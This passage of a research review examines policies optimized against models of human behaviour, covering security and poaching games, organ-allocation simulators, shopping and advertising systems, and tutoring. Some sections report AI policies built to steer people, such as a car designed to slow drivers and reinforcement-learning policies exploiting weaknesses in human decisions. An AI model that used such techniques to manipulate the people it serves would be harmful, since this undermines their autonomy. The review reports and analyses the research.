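| Intelligence experts, 8 gates, revised model | 22 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, weights from the 8-gate game | 22 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 22 | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The revised model transferred reasonably well to people and games outside its data. The experts, current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit, chose more profitable targets than the online workers did, but weights learned from the online workers still gave the defender a small advantage. Re-estimating the weights helped in the larger game.

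Part of that advantage came from leaving the robust defence untuned. When Nguyen and colleagues used the revised model to improve the robust defence and choose its β, the model-based defence won only 5 sets and lost 3, with 14 undecided. So a more accurate model helped both defences, and robustness mattered most when the model was poor.

Planning for an error-prone attacker, as quantal response does, can also be more robust than planning for a perfect one. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) found this in a case study of deception in computer networks, where the quantal response plan performed better when the attacker model was wrong. The study used a λ from physical-security experiments because nobody had yet estimated it from real attacks in that setting.

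### Attackers who come back

The airport experiments gave attackers little reason to change their approach, because each reward set was a new problem. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) invited the same people back for five rounds over several weeks. The participants played poachers choosing where to set a snare in a park of 25 cells, with nine rangers on patrol. Before each choice, they could see how likely every cell was to have a ranger.

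The first round used a maximin patrol plan, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. Kar and colleagues then fitted a model to the attacks, computed the best patrols against it, and repeated this after every round. Each model had its own group of participants, and an average of 38 people per group completed all five rounds.

Kar and colleagues had to correct the revised model of Nguyen and colleagues before they could use it. When they fitted it to the first-round attacks, ranger coverage got a positive weight, as if rangers attracted poachers. The best plan against such a model keeps the nine rangers in nine fixed cells and leaves the other 16 permanently unguarded. One likely reason for the positive weight is that the cautious plan had put more rangers where there were more animals, so the effects of the two were hard to separate in the data. Kar and colleagues blamed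 the assumption that people respond linearly to probabilities. They let the model treat low and moderate risks as smaller than they were, which gave coverage the expected negative effect.

The corrected models still did badly at first. In the second round, patrols based on any of three established models did significantly worse than keeping the cautious plan. In one park, the cautious plan lost an average of 0.18 points per attack, while patrols based on one of the models lost 5.26. That model made up its early losses in another park by the fifth round, but the other two never did.

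Kar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the cautious plan had shown poachers only a few combinations of animals, distance and risk, so the models had no data on how people would respond to the rest, and more records of the same plan would not have helped. Second, the poachers reacted to their own results. About 75% of those who had succeeded chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. They could already see the new patrol probabilities, so their experience changed how they responded to the policy rather than what they knew about it.

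A fourth model, SHARP, makes cells more or less attractive according to past successes and failures. It estimates the appeal of unfamiliar cells from the most similar familiar ones, and gives these adjustments a quarter of their full weight after the first round. Patrols based on SHARP did better than the cautious plan and patrols based on the other models in every round after the first. In one park, Kar and colleagues also tested a version of SharP with the adjustments at full weight from the start. This version did better than a model without adaptation but worse than standard SHARP, which suggests that modelling adaptation and limiting trust in early data both helped.

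### Drivers who learn to anticipate a robot car

The closest laboratory test of the Lucas critique is a driving-simulator study, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022). Participants shared the road with an autonomous car designed to slow them down. They earned points for making progress and lost points for crashing. The car's model included this scoring and assumed that each driver would respond to the car's moves in whatever way earned the most points. It therefore predicted that drivers would yield when the car moved into their lane.

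This was a structural model, not a clone, and the goals it assigned to drivers matched the game's scoring. But it treated every meeting as a separate game in which the car moved first and the driver reacted. A driver who had met the car several times could anticipate its move and pass before it arrived.

Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass after watching the start of each encounter. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. Online participants yielded significantly less often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they rarely yielded even at first. The drivers got significantly further along the road in the last encounter than in the first in all three settings.

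People's responses changed even though the car's policy and the situations stayed the same, as the Lucas critique predicts. Results from the first encounters are close to J(π,H0), and results from the last are closer to J(π,Hπ). Drivers had practised alone until they reached expert-level scores, so it is less likely that they just became better at driving. But the experiment had no comparison group, so they might still have been getting used to sharing the road with any other car.

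Sagheb and colleagues also fitted one clone to the drivers' first four highway encounters and another to their last four, then used both to test new controllers. The drivers were beside the same car throughout, but a designer who had recorded only the early encounters would have had a clone that yielded more than the drivers later did.

Making the robot less predictable seemed to help. In another experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone that tried to make them wait. One version always gave way at the same distance, while the other varied the distance so that people couldn't predict when it would give way. The predictable drone spent significantly more time backing away. That time also increased over 25 crossings, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, so this experiment gives only weak evidence that people adapted.

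In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) then gave the car a model of how its present behaviour would change a driver's later strategy. Twenty people met this car, the original, and the original with random variation added to its movements, 30 times each on a highway and at an intersection. All three cars influenced people at first, but only the one that modelled drivers' adaptation kept doing so.

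The same drivers kept yielding to one of the cars, which makes it less likely that the earlier decline came only from drivers getting used to the simulator. However, the statistical tests appear to count repeated encounters with the same 20 people as separate observations, which would overstate the certainty of the results. The car also succeeded only by its own measure, since drivers earned fewer points when it slowed them down.

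### When people learn and the policy still works

Policies optimized against learned models can also steer real people. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted neural networks to people's behaviour in simple laboratory tasks, then used reinforcement learning to find policies that pushed the networks towards a chosen behaviour. They tested the policies on real participants in three experiments, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response, and trusting a partner with money. People's behaviour moved in the intended direction in all three.

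This is important counter-evidence, because the policies were deliberately optimized to exploit a model's weaknesses and still worked on people, who evidently shared those weaknesses. The participants were also learning during the tasks, and the networks took their earlier choices and rewards into account. But the participants had little chance to learn about the policy itself, for instance by facing it again on another day and trying to resist it.

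The number of encounters alone therefore doesn't decide whether a policy will keep working. The earlier robot car lost influence within 12 encounters per setting, while the later one kept it for 30. The later car's model included the kind of learning that the earlier car's model left out, as SHARP did for the poachers. What people learn and whether they gain by using it against the policy matter more than the number of encounters. Hanabi experts who work out an agent's habits have good reason to cooperate with them, but a driver who works out the earlier car's habits can use them to get past it.

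The strength of optimization also matters, though the clearest evidence comes from simulation. In two of their kitchens, Carroll and colleagues replaced the clone-trained agent with a planner that calculated nearly the best possible action against a clone, which they had to make fully predictable for the calculation to be feasible. The planner did well with that exact clone, but with the stand-in clone, fitted to the other half of the same recordings, it could get stuck in loops and do much worse. The agent trained by reinforcement learning with a clone of the same people handled the change of partner much better.

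## Can rules for groups of people be designed on models of past behaviour?

A tax or a system for sharing donated organs applies to many people at once, so its results depend on how people react to one another as well as to the rule. If the richest member of a group stops paying into a common fund, the others soon have less to share and less reason to pay. A simulator used to design such a rule must predict these reactions for a group that has never lived under that rule.

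### A rule designed to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four people played an investment game for money. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule then divided it among the four players.

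Koster and colleagues compared three standard rules for dividing the fund. A "strict egalitarian" rule splits it equally, so each coin a player puts in returns 0.4 coins to every player, including the contributor. Players lose money by contributing even though the group gains, and contributions fell from round to round. A "libertarian" rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution, which encourages people to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. Poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat.

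To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues recorded thousands of games and fitted behavioural clones to them. Each clone was a neural network that predicted a player's next contribution from what everyone had contributed and received so far. Reinforcement learning then adjusted a redistribution rule to win as many of the clones' votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament of standard rules. The votes came from a simple formula that made a clone more likely to vote for a rule the more that rule paid it relative to its starting coins.

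They repeated this cycle, testing new rules on new people and adding those games to the clones' training data, so the final clones had learned from people playing under earlier versions of the AI's rule. This makes optimization less likely to produce situations unlike those in the clones' training data. Each newly trained assistant posed that risk for the WildChat clone. Koster and colleagues didn't compare these clones with ones fitted only to the first batch of games, so it isn't clear how much the fresh data helped.

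Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the resulting rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

### How real people voted

More than 2,500 new people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the standard rules, then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

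The study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, also reports how the clones voted. The table shows the AI rule's vote share against its closest rival and against a fourth rule, which Koster and colleagues designed using simulated "rational" players instead of clones.

| Coins given to each of the three other players (the richest gets 10) | Clones' votes, against liberal egalitarian | People's votes, against liberal egalitarian | People's votes, against the "rational" rule |
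|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

The clones predicted that the AI's rule would narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. With people, it won easily when everyone started equal and lost when inequality was greatest. Against the libertarian rule, it did better with people than with clones at every level. The simulator was good enough to find a rule that people liked overall, but it was poor at predicting the levels of inequality at which the rule would succeed.

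The problem may lie more in the voting formula than in the clones' play. The clones' contributions looked much like people's, but people's votes against the liberal egalitarian rule also depended on the total coins they received, which the formula did not include.

Koster and colleagues also asked whether people could design a better rule. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour to act as referees who divided the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players who had tried both a human referee and the AI's rule gave 62.4% of their votes to the AI's rule. The human referees tended to be too lenient with rich players who contributed little and to give poorer players too little for their contributions. However, the referees had practised on only a few games, while the AI had trained on millions.

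### Why assuming rational players wasn't enough

If people simply learn to earn as much as they can, a designer shouldn't need human data. Koster and colleagues tested this by training another rule with simulated players that were given the exact rule. After each round, these players changed their contributions in the direction that would have earned them more if everyone else had contributed the same as before. The players used the same voting formula as the clones.

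When players started with unequal amounts, the resulting rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. But with real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less, including the players the rule favoured. Of 736 participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained with clones. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well.

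The rich players had good reason to stop paying into a fund that returned them almost nothing. The mistake was probably in how the simulation represented self-interest. Its players started from a random level of generosity and adjusted gradually, at speeds chosen so that they would settle near the end of the ten rounds. A rich simulated player may have kept contributing for longer than a real one would. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but assuming self-interest isn't a full substitute for data, because a designer must also specify how quickly people learn and what they expect others to do. A rule optimized against the simulation can exploit a mistake in either.

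### A common pool that can run dry

In the investment game, players get new coins every round, so a bad rule does limited damage. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which a bad rule can leave the group with nothing. A pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the rule hands out units from the pool to four players, who choose how much to give back and keep the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40%, up to the pool's maximum, but the pool never recovers once it is empty.

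If everyone gets an equal share, players can keep their units and let others refill the pool. Only 5% of groups under this rule lasted the full 40 rounds. If shares are instead proportional to what each player last gave back, a player who gives nothing once gets nothing in the next round and can never contribute again. Under that rule, 60% of games lasted 40 rounds, but none of them still had all four players taking part.

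To train their clones, Koster and colleagues recorded several hundred games under randomly chosen mixtures of these two rules. Choosing the mixtures at random rules out the confounding that misled the phone company, whose staff chose which customers received offers. An AI agent then learned to hand out units to maximize the clones' total earnings. It shared more equally when the pool was full. When players gave nothing back, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then made them a generous new offer.

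With new people, 65% of the agent's games lasted to the end, and in 55% of those all four players were still active. Total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule and were divided more equally. The clones had closely predicted earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted.

The clones were also accurate for a rule that was absent from their training data. Koster and colleagues noticed that the agent's generosity depended on the size of the pool, so they wrote a simple formula that shares proportionally until the pool is nearly full and then shares more equally. The formula did about as well as the agent both in simulations with the clones and with real people. This is good evidence that a clone can stay accurate when the policy changes, although the formula combined two kinds of sharing already in the training data.

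After retraining on games from another 453 groups, the agent produced higher but less equal earnings than the simple formula. Players preferred the formula and found it fairer and easier to understand. Part of that preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but told players only that the agent aimed to maximize everyone's earnings.

The agent's policy worked better because people adapted to it. When groups played three games in a row, earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained agent and fell under the proportional rule. As in Hanabi, the players had little reason to defeat a policy that was helping them. The participants all came from the UK and the US, and an experiment of about half an hour can't show how people would treat such a rule after years under it.

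### Taxes designed without human data

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used simulated workers that were not trained on human data. The workers gathered wood and stone, traded, built houses and paid income tax, and each was trained by reinforcement learning to balance income against effort. A planner learned alongside them, setting the tax rate for each of seven income brackets and dividing the revenue equally among the workers.

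The workers kept learning as taxes changed, so the simulation included a form of behavioural response. They learned, for example, to avoid tax by alternating between periods of high and low income. The planner's taxes scored 16% higher on equality multiplied by productivity than rates from the Saez formula, a standard method in economics for calculating tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax.

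The experiment with people didn't test that 16% gain. The planner had changed its rates from period to period, but Zheng and colleagues gave people a single schedule. They chose it from several that had matched or beaten the standard ones in simulation, where it had done only about as well as the Saez rates. They also removed trading, because no version of the trading screen was easy enough to use, and lowered the income brackets to a third of their original levels, because people earned less than the simulated workers.

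Groups of four online workers in the US played five-minute games under the AI's tax schedule, the Saez rates, US federal rates and no tax. In the first batch, the AI's schedule did about as well as the Saez rates on equality and productivity, and its only statistically significant advantage was over having no tax. For the second batch, Zheng and colleagues reported a measure of welfare that gives poorer players more weight, on which the AI's schedule did significantly better than all three alternatives.

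These results are encouraging but fragile. To remove games with connection problems or inactive players, Zheng and colleagues excluded the 14 games, out of 125, in which total output was below 1,000 coins. Output is part of what they were measuring, so excluding low-output games could make a tax schedule that discouraged work look better than it was.

People also blocked one another's access to wood and stone, and sometimes trapped other players in corners. The simulated workers had learned that blocking wasn't worth the effort, partly because they could profit from trade. Zheng and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the lack of trade in the version people played, but also think people commonly see blocking as a good strategy. A simulation of workers who pursue income can therefore include tax avoidance and still leave out an obvious way to compete.

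### Replaying the transplant waiting list

For years, national policy for sharing donated organs in the United States has drawn on simulations of past decisions. When an organ becomes available, an allocation rule ranks the patients who could receive it. The first patient's transplant surgeon or physician consults with the patient and accepts or declines the organ. If they decline, the organ is offered to the next patient on the list.

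The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data for the government, builds simulators of this process. A simulator takes the patients and donors from a past period and ranks the patients under a proposed rule. It then uses a statistical model, fitted to past decisions, to determine who accepts each organ. That model is in effect a behavioural clone of doctors and patients.

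The allocation of donated livers provided an early test. A patient's MELD score runs from 6 to 40 and measures the risk of dying within three months. In June 2013, a policy called Share 35 gave priority to patients throughout a large region with scores of 35 or more, ahead of less sick patients close to the donor. *Liver Simulated Allocation Modeling* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared a simulator's results with what happened in the years before and after the change. The simulator correctly predicted that transplants would increase and that fewer patients would die waiting, but it overestimated how much the sharing of livers within and between regions would increase.

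### When doctors become choosier

The liver simulator assumed that doctors would respond to offers under Share 35 as they had before. *Changes in Acceptances Patterns Under Share 35* (Washburn, Edwards and Harper, 2015) tested this using offers of livers that were eventually transplanted. Offers to patients with scores above 35 rose from 4,809 in the year before the change to 10,141 in a year after it. The acceptance rate for these patients fell from 22.3% to 16.3%, while the rate for patients with lower scores fell from 9.7% to 8.8%. The sickest patients' share of the livers accepted across these two groups still rose from 20% to 30%.

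Washburn and colleagues suggest that transplant programmes may have become more selective. But the acceptance rate could have fallen without any change in how doctors judge offers, because wider sharing brings offers from farther away, which doctors may always have been more reluctant to accept. A simulator that accounts for distance could predict those refusals from the old records.

It could not predict that a surgeon would decline the kind of liver they used to accept because another is now likely to arrive soon. In an invented example, half of all livers give a patient an 80% chance of long-term survival and the other half give 60%, so the average is 70%. A surgeon is offered one of the weaker livers. Under the old rule, the patient has a 30% risk of dying before the next offer. Accepting gives a 60% chance of survival, while waiting for the next liver gives 0.7 × 70%, or 49%, so the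 surgeon accepts.

Now suppose that wider sharing brings offers more often and reduces the risk of dying before the next one to 10%. Waiting then gives at least 0.9 × 70%, or 63%, so the surgeon declines the same liver for the same patient. An acceptance model fitted to the old records would miss this behavioural response. A model that treats acceptance as a choice between this organ and a possible later one could predict the new decision, given good estimates of what doctors and patients care about.

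More selective surgeons could help explain why the simulator overestimated sharing. When a distant patient's surgeon declined a liver, less sick patients near the donor were next in line. But the two liver studies don't establish this was the cause.

Hospitals may also respond differently from one another. In February 2020, a new liver policy replaced the old regions with circles around the donor's hospital. Livers then tended to leave areas where patients had been receiving transplants at lower MELD scores. *Acuity circles allocation policy impact on waitlist mortality* proposes that hospitals in those areas came under pressure to change which organs they accepted, while hospitals in areas with higher scores did not. If so, a single national acceptance model would miss changes in both average acceptance behaviour and the differences between hospitals.

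### A correct forecast of no change

A rule change that followed a lawsuit made it possible to test the lung simulator. A patient in New York City had been unable to get priority for lungs donated a few miles away in New Jersey, because those lungs went first to everyone on the list in the donor's service area. In November 2017, a new rule replaced these areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. *Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing* (Lehr, Skeans and Valapour, 2020) compared the simulator's predictions with data from the year before the change and the year after. The rates in the table are per 100 patient-years on the waiting list.

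| | Simulated, old rule | Simulated, new rule | Observed, year before | Observed, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 137.5 | 137.0 | 206.9 | 202.5 |
| Deaths while waiting | 13.6 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

The simulator correctly predicted no meaningful overall change. This is weak evidence that it modelled the effects of the new rule accurately, because assuming that the rule would do nothing gives the same prediction.

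The simulator's predictions about groups of patients were more informative but less accurate. It predicted slightly more transplants for patients with restrictive lung diseases such as pulmonary fibrosis, and slightly fewer for those with obstructive diseases such as COPD. Neither shift occurred. For the most urgent patients, with lung allocation scores of 60 or more, it predicted a 15% rise in the transplant rate. The actual rise was 11%, which is close but could be due to chance. It predicted no change at hospitals performing fewer than ten transplants a year. Rates there fell, but those hospitals had only 152 of the 7,601 patients.

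The simulation used patients from 2009 to 2011 because the court case left no time to update the data. By the time of the new rule, the share of patients aged 65 or over had risen from 18.5% to 30.9%, and the share with restrictive diseases from 43.5% to 55.6%. The number of lung donors grew by 41% between 2011 and 2018, and a 2015 revision had changed how the allocation score ranked patients.

These changes largely explain why the observed transplant rates were so much higher than the simulated ones. They may also explain the missing shifts between groups, since the same rule can distribute organs differently when patients and their scores differ. Another possible explanation is that doctors changed which lungs they accepted, and Lehr and colleagues note that the simulator can't account for such changes. Running the simulator again with patients from the year before the new rule would show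 how much of the error came from the old data.

The kidney simulator has had the same problem. *Increasing Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black and Asian Patients* used it to study an extension of the kidney rules that took effect in December 2014, but the software could use only data on patients and donors from 2010.

### What a simulated rule change can tell policymakers

In *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system* (2024), Wood, Weaver and colleagues from the registry and several universities later set out how to run and interpret these simulations. They advise researchers to start with a specific question and design the acceptance model and other parts to answer it. Researchers should then test each part, and the whole simulator, against a recent period, and limit their conclusions to what the results support. They should also keep the simulation as close as possible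 to the system that produced the data.

They also argue that the results are estimates of what would have happened in a past period if the allocation rule alone had been different, not forecasts. In the notation used earlier, a simulation estimates J(π,H0), because it keeps doctors' responses as they were. The difference between that estimate and what happens years later reflects both simulator errors and changes in doctors' behaviour, patients, donors and medical technology.

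Policymakers still have to decide how to account for the changes in behaviour that a new rule may cause. A 2024 study by Blandon and colleagues tried to include them by altering the liver simulator's acceptance model, making doctors more willing to use nearby livers and less willing to accept offers near the top of the list. Wood and colleagues object that the study didn't justify the size of these changes. They recommend fitting a new acceptance model to recent data and comparing any assumed change in behaviour with the changes seen after earlier reforms. On that advice, the fall in acceptance after Share 35 would be a useful starting point for judging what another expansion of sharing might do.

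Newer simulators use somewhat better data. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* describes one that closely reproduced the size of the waiting list, the number of transplants and the ages of patients from 2006 to 2017. Its developers estimated that ending a programme that matches older donors with older patients would make waiting times less unequal for younger adults and slightly improve overall survival, but reduce older patients' access to transplants. The match with past records supports the simulator's account of H0, but doesn't establish whether doctors would become more or less selective once the programme ended. Another kidney simulator, *simKAP*, explicitly models decision making.

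Optimized rules make these assumptions about doctors more important. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* (Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan, 2022) used mathematical optimization to choose a different sharing area around each donor location, so that every transplant centre would have a similar supply of livers for its patients. The researchers then tested a version of the plan on the registry's liver simulator. Compared with the rule in force until 2020, average deaths fell from 3,745 to 3,568 a year, while the average distance a liver travelled rose from 199 to 258 nautical miles. The reduction of 177 deaths a year depends on doctors accepting the more distant livers as often as they do in the simulator.

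## What happened when models of customers and students were used to choose policies?

An online shop can easily test a new search engine on some of its customers, and a school system can give some students their lessons in a different order, whereas a transplant registry can't try a new allocation rule on a random half of the country's patients. Field experiments on customers and students show whether a policy chosen with a model of people works on real people, and sometimes why it doesn't.

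### A simulated shopping site

In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a simulator of shoppers on Taobao, Alibaba's retail site, and used it to train a search engine. When a customer sends a request, the engine chooses a list of numbers that determines how it ranks the goods. The customer then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. The reward is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise.

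Shi and colleagues collected about 400 million records by showing some of the site's users rankings that an engine chose at random. Random choices prevent the confounding that misled the phone company. The researchers then trained one network to generate customers and another to generate their behaviour. They rewarded the second network when a third couldn't tell real shopping sessions from those generated by the simulated customers and a simulated engine. The result is still a behavioural clone in the sense used here, because it only imitates. But its training compared simulated sessions with real ones, whereas ordinary cloning fits one recorded response at a time.

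Shi and colleagues noticed that a powerful learning algorithm could easily exploit the simulator's errors. They wanted to keep the new policy close to the old one, where the simulator was more accurate, but assumed that a designer often has no copy of the old policy to compare with. Since most past actions had been small, they reduced the reward for large ones:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + ρ × max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

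Here ‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ is the size at which the penalty begins, and ρ is the penalty's strength. With their settings of μ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, an action of size 0.51 earns two-thirds of the usual reward.

In a live test, the policy trained with this penalty consistently led to more sales, by number and by value, than one trained without it. Both were trained in the same simulator with the same learning algorithm, so this is good evidence that the unrestricted policy had exploited errors in the simulator. However, the penalty is crude, because an unusual combination of small numbers can take the engine just as far from the records without being penalized.

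Shi and colleagues also compared the penalized policy with two policies learned directly from the records. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages it displayed, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two, and its revenue was more than 2% higher. Those two policies were fairly weak baselines, since they mainly imitated whichever random rankings had preceded a purchase. Shi and colleagues didn't report a comparison with Taobao's regular engine, or how large a gain the simulator had predicted, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

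To see how quickly a policy goes out of date, the researchers trained one on a single day's data and tested it on simulators fitted to records from a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random ranking shrank with time. A policy trained on a simulator built by ordinary behavior cloning lost its advantage faster, and after a month it did worse than random ranking. No live shoppers took part, so like other cross-simulator evaluations, this comparison can't show how well the policies would work with real people.

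*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes the simulator because the engine's actions don't affect what the user does in the next round. Once a simulated customer buys or leaves, the simulator draws the next customer and request at random, so it can't represent customers who stop using the site after getting poor results.

### When higher pay seemed to keep couriers away

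In *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) worked with a large food-delivery platform that pays couriers extra allowances at certain times of day. The policy divides a budget between time periods so that enough couriers are working when customers order. Human managers had put more money into periods with too few couriers.

An ordinary model fitted to the platform's records predicted that higher allowances would reduce the number of orders delivered. Optimizing against it would have led the platform to cancel every allowance. The phone company's clone made a similar mistake because its records didn't show which customers were wavering. Chen and colleagues show that a model can get the direction of an effect wrong even with complete records, if the old policy was consistent enough.

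Their example is a ball at height y. A push of size a moves it to y + a, apart from some random noise. The old controller tries to keep the ball at 62.5 and almost always pushes by

a = (62.5 − y) / 15

Rearranging this gives y = 62.5 − 15a, so the ball's next position can be written in two ways:

next position = y + a

next position = 62.5 − 14a

Both equations fit the controller's records about equally well. But the first correctly implies that a larger push moves the ball up, while the second implies that it moves the ball down by 14 times as much. Only the controller's small random deviations from its rule can show which equation is right, and training a model for average accuracy gives those deviations little weight.

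Chen and colleagues designed a training method, GALILEO, to prepare the simulator for a hypothetical policy that would bring out its worst errors. The method first trains a model to imitate the managers' decisions and uses it to set allowances in the simulator. It then trains two networks to distinguish the simulated records from the real ones. One uses the situation, the allowance and the outcome, while the other uses only the situation and the allowance, so comparing their outputs shows where the simulated outcomes in particular look wrong. The method rewards the simulator for realistic outcomes and gives extra weight to real records it reproduces badly, even if they are rare.

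The corrected model predicted that higher allowances bring in more couriers. Chen and colleagues also checked it against data from a randomized trial, where it ranked the effects of allowances sensibly and the ordinary model did not. They then used it to plan allowances in six cities. Compared with the managers' policy, the new policy improved the supply of couriers in all six, by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points. This is a stronger comparison than the one on Taobao because the baseline was the policy already in use.

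The ordinary model's mistake was unusually easy to spot because everyone on the project expected higher pay to attract couriers. A chatbot designer has no such expectation about, say, the effect of a third clarifying question. Checking how well a model fits past data doesn't reveal such mistakes either. In tests on simulated robots, an ordinary model fitted its training data slightly better than GALILEO did, but it was less accurate on data from other policies, and its errors on that data grew as training continued. In the same robot tasks, errors built up so much over 1,000 steps that no model, including GALILEO, produced a reasonable policy, so Chen and colleagues limited planning to 40 steps or fewer.

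The delivery test measured how couriers responded to the new allowances but didn't separate their first reaction from what they learned later. If couriers learn which hours pay best, some may work only those hours.

### How people learn to ignore advertisements

Engineers at Google found a way to measure this kind of learning directly. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how the ads people have seen affect their willingness to click on search ads. People learn to overlook ads after seeing many poor ones and become more inclined to click after seeing good ones. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same work, distinguishes the effect a company sees during an experiment from the effect after a full launch, when users have changed their behaviour in response.

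In an invented example, a search page shows three ads and each gets 2 clicks per 100 pages, for a total of 6. The company adds a fourth ad of the same quality. At first, users still click at the old rate and the total rises to 8, so four ads look better in a short experiment or a model fitted to short-term clicks. Over the following months, users become less willing to click, and each ad gets only 1.4 clicks, so the total falls to 5.6, lower than with three ads.

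Running the experiment for longer isn't enough to isolate this learning, because the immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Even small variations can hide what users have learned. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for these variations with a statistical model, so they instead showed both groups the same ads after several months. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had seen earlier.

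That comparison gives no answer until the treatment ends. To follow users as they learned, Hohnhold and colleagues added a group that they drew afresh every day. Its members saw the new ads for one day and the old ones almost all the rest of the time. With the figures from the example, the three groups look like this:

| Group | Ads on earlier days | Ads today | Clicks per 100 pages (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
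| Control | Three | Three | 6.0 |
| Drawn afresh each day | Three | Four | 8.0 |
| Long-term treatment | Four | Four | 5.6 |

The last two groups see identical pages on the same day, so the season affects them equally and the difference of 2.4 clicks comes from learning. The freshly drawn group measures J(π,H0), the long-term group measures J(π,Hπ), and the gap between them is the behavioural response. Because Google always had people accustomed to the old policy, it could keep measuring J(π,H0) for months instead of only in the first days after a launch.

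Hohnhold and colleagues applied this method to ten changes in the number of ads and the way the system ranked them. In each case, users' average willingness to click moved towards a new stable level. The path was roughly

change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

where L is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. If half of the learning took 60 days (another invented figure), only about 15% of it would have happened by the end of a two-week trial.

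These studies usually took about three months each, so Google also built models to predict the eventual change from the quality of the ads. The models worked for a fairly large class of changes to the ad system, but the effects of changes to the page design were much harder to predict. The models are reduced-form and don't represent what users want or believe, but they could still forecast behavioural response because their data came from people who had experienced many different policies. Hohnhold and colleagues had very few such studies to fit the models to, and they warn that standard checks can overstate a model's accuracy when several of the studies tested similar changes.

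Google changed its policies as a result. In 2011, it altered the formula that decides which ads appear and in what order, giving more weight to how satisfied users are after clicking. Over two years, it also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business, but they give no figures. The measured learning could be an artefact of tracking browsers by cookies, the small files that identify them. Hohnhold and colleagues argue against this because ad quality reliably predicted the measured changes, which would be odd if cookies were the cause. The experiments don't measure how advertisers respond, for example by changing their bids when space becomes scarce.

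Learning can also take days instead of months. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com in which a button that used to open the Outlook.com website opened the Mail app instead. The new button got more clicks than the old one at first, but its lead shrank rapidly each day. The experimenters believe people were clicking it out of habit or confusion until they learned what it did. The experimenters stopped the test early to avoid annoying users. A policy trained to maximize first-day clicks would have favoured the change.

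### A fractions tutor that looked better in simulation

Teaching is unusual because the policy is supposed to change the people it acts on, so a model of a student has to predict learning. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a common model, a student either has or hasn't learned a skill, and each exercise gives some chance of learning it. A student who doesn't know the skill can guess correctly, and one who does can slip and answer wrongly. Suppose the model estimates that a student has a 50% chance of knowing how to add fractions, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly and a 10% chance of slipping. After one correct answer, the estimate rises from 50% to about 82%. A tutoring program can use these estimates to decide when to move on to another skill.

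Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, proposed a way to check such policies before they reach a classroom. The usual practice was to derive a teaching policy from a student model and then estimate its benefit on the same model, which can make the policy look better than it is. They suggested fitting several plausible student models and simulating every candidate policy on each one, which gives a table with a row for each policy and a column for each model. A policy that does well in every column of this cross-simulator evaluation is the safer choice.

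The idea came from a disappointing classroom experiment. The researchers had designed new policies using data from more than 1,000 children who worked through a fractions tutor, partly in random order. None of these policies did significantly better than a simple baseline that cycled through the topics. The simulations had given every student 40 problems. In the classroom, the baseline's exercises were quicker, so its students completed about 48 on average, while students under the other policies completed 28 or fewer.

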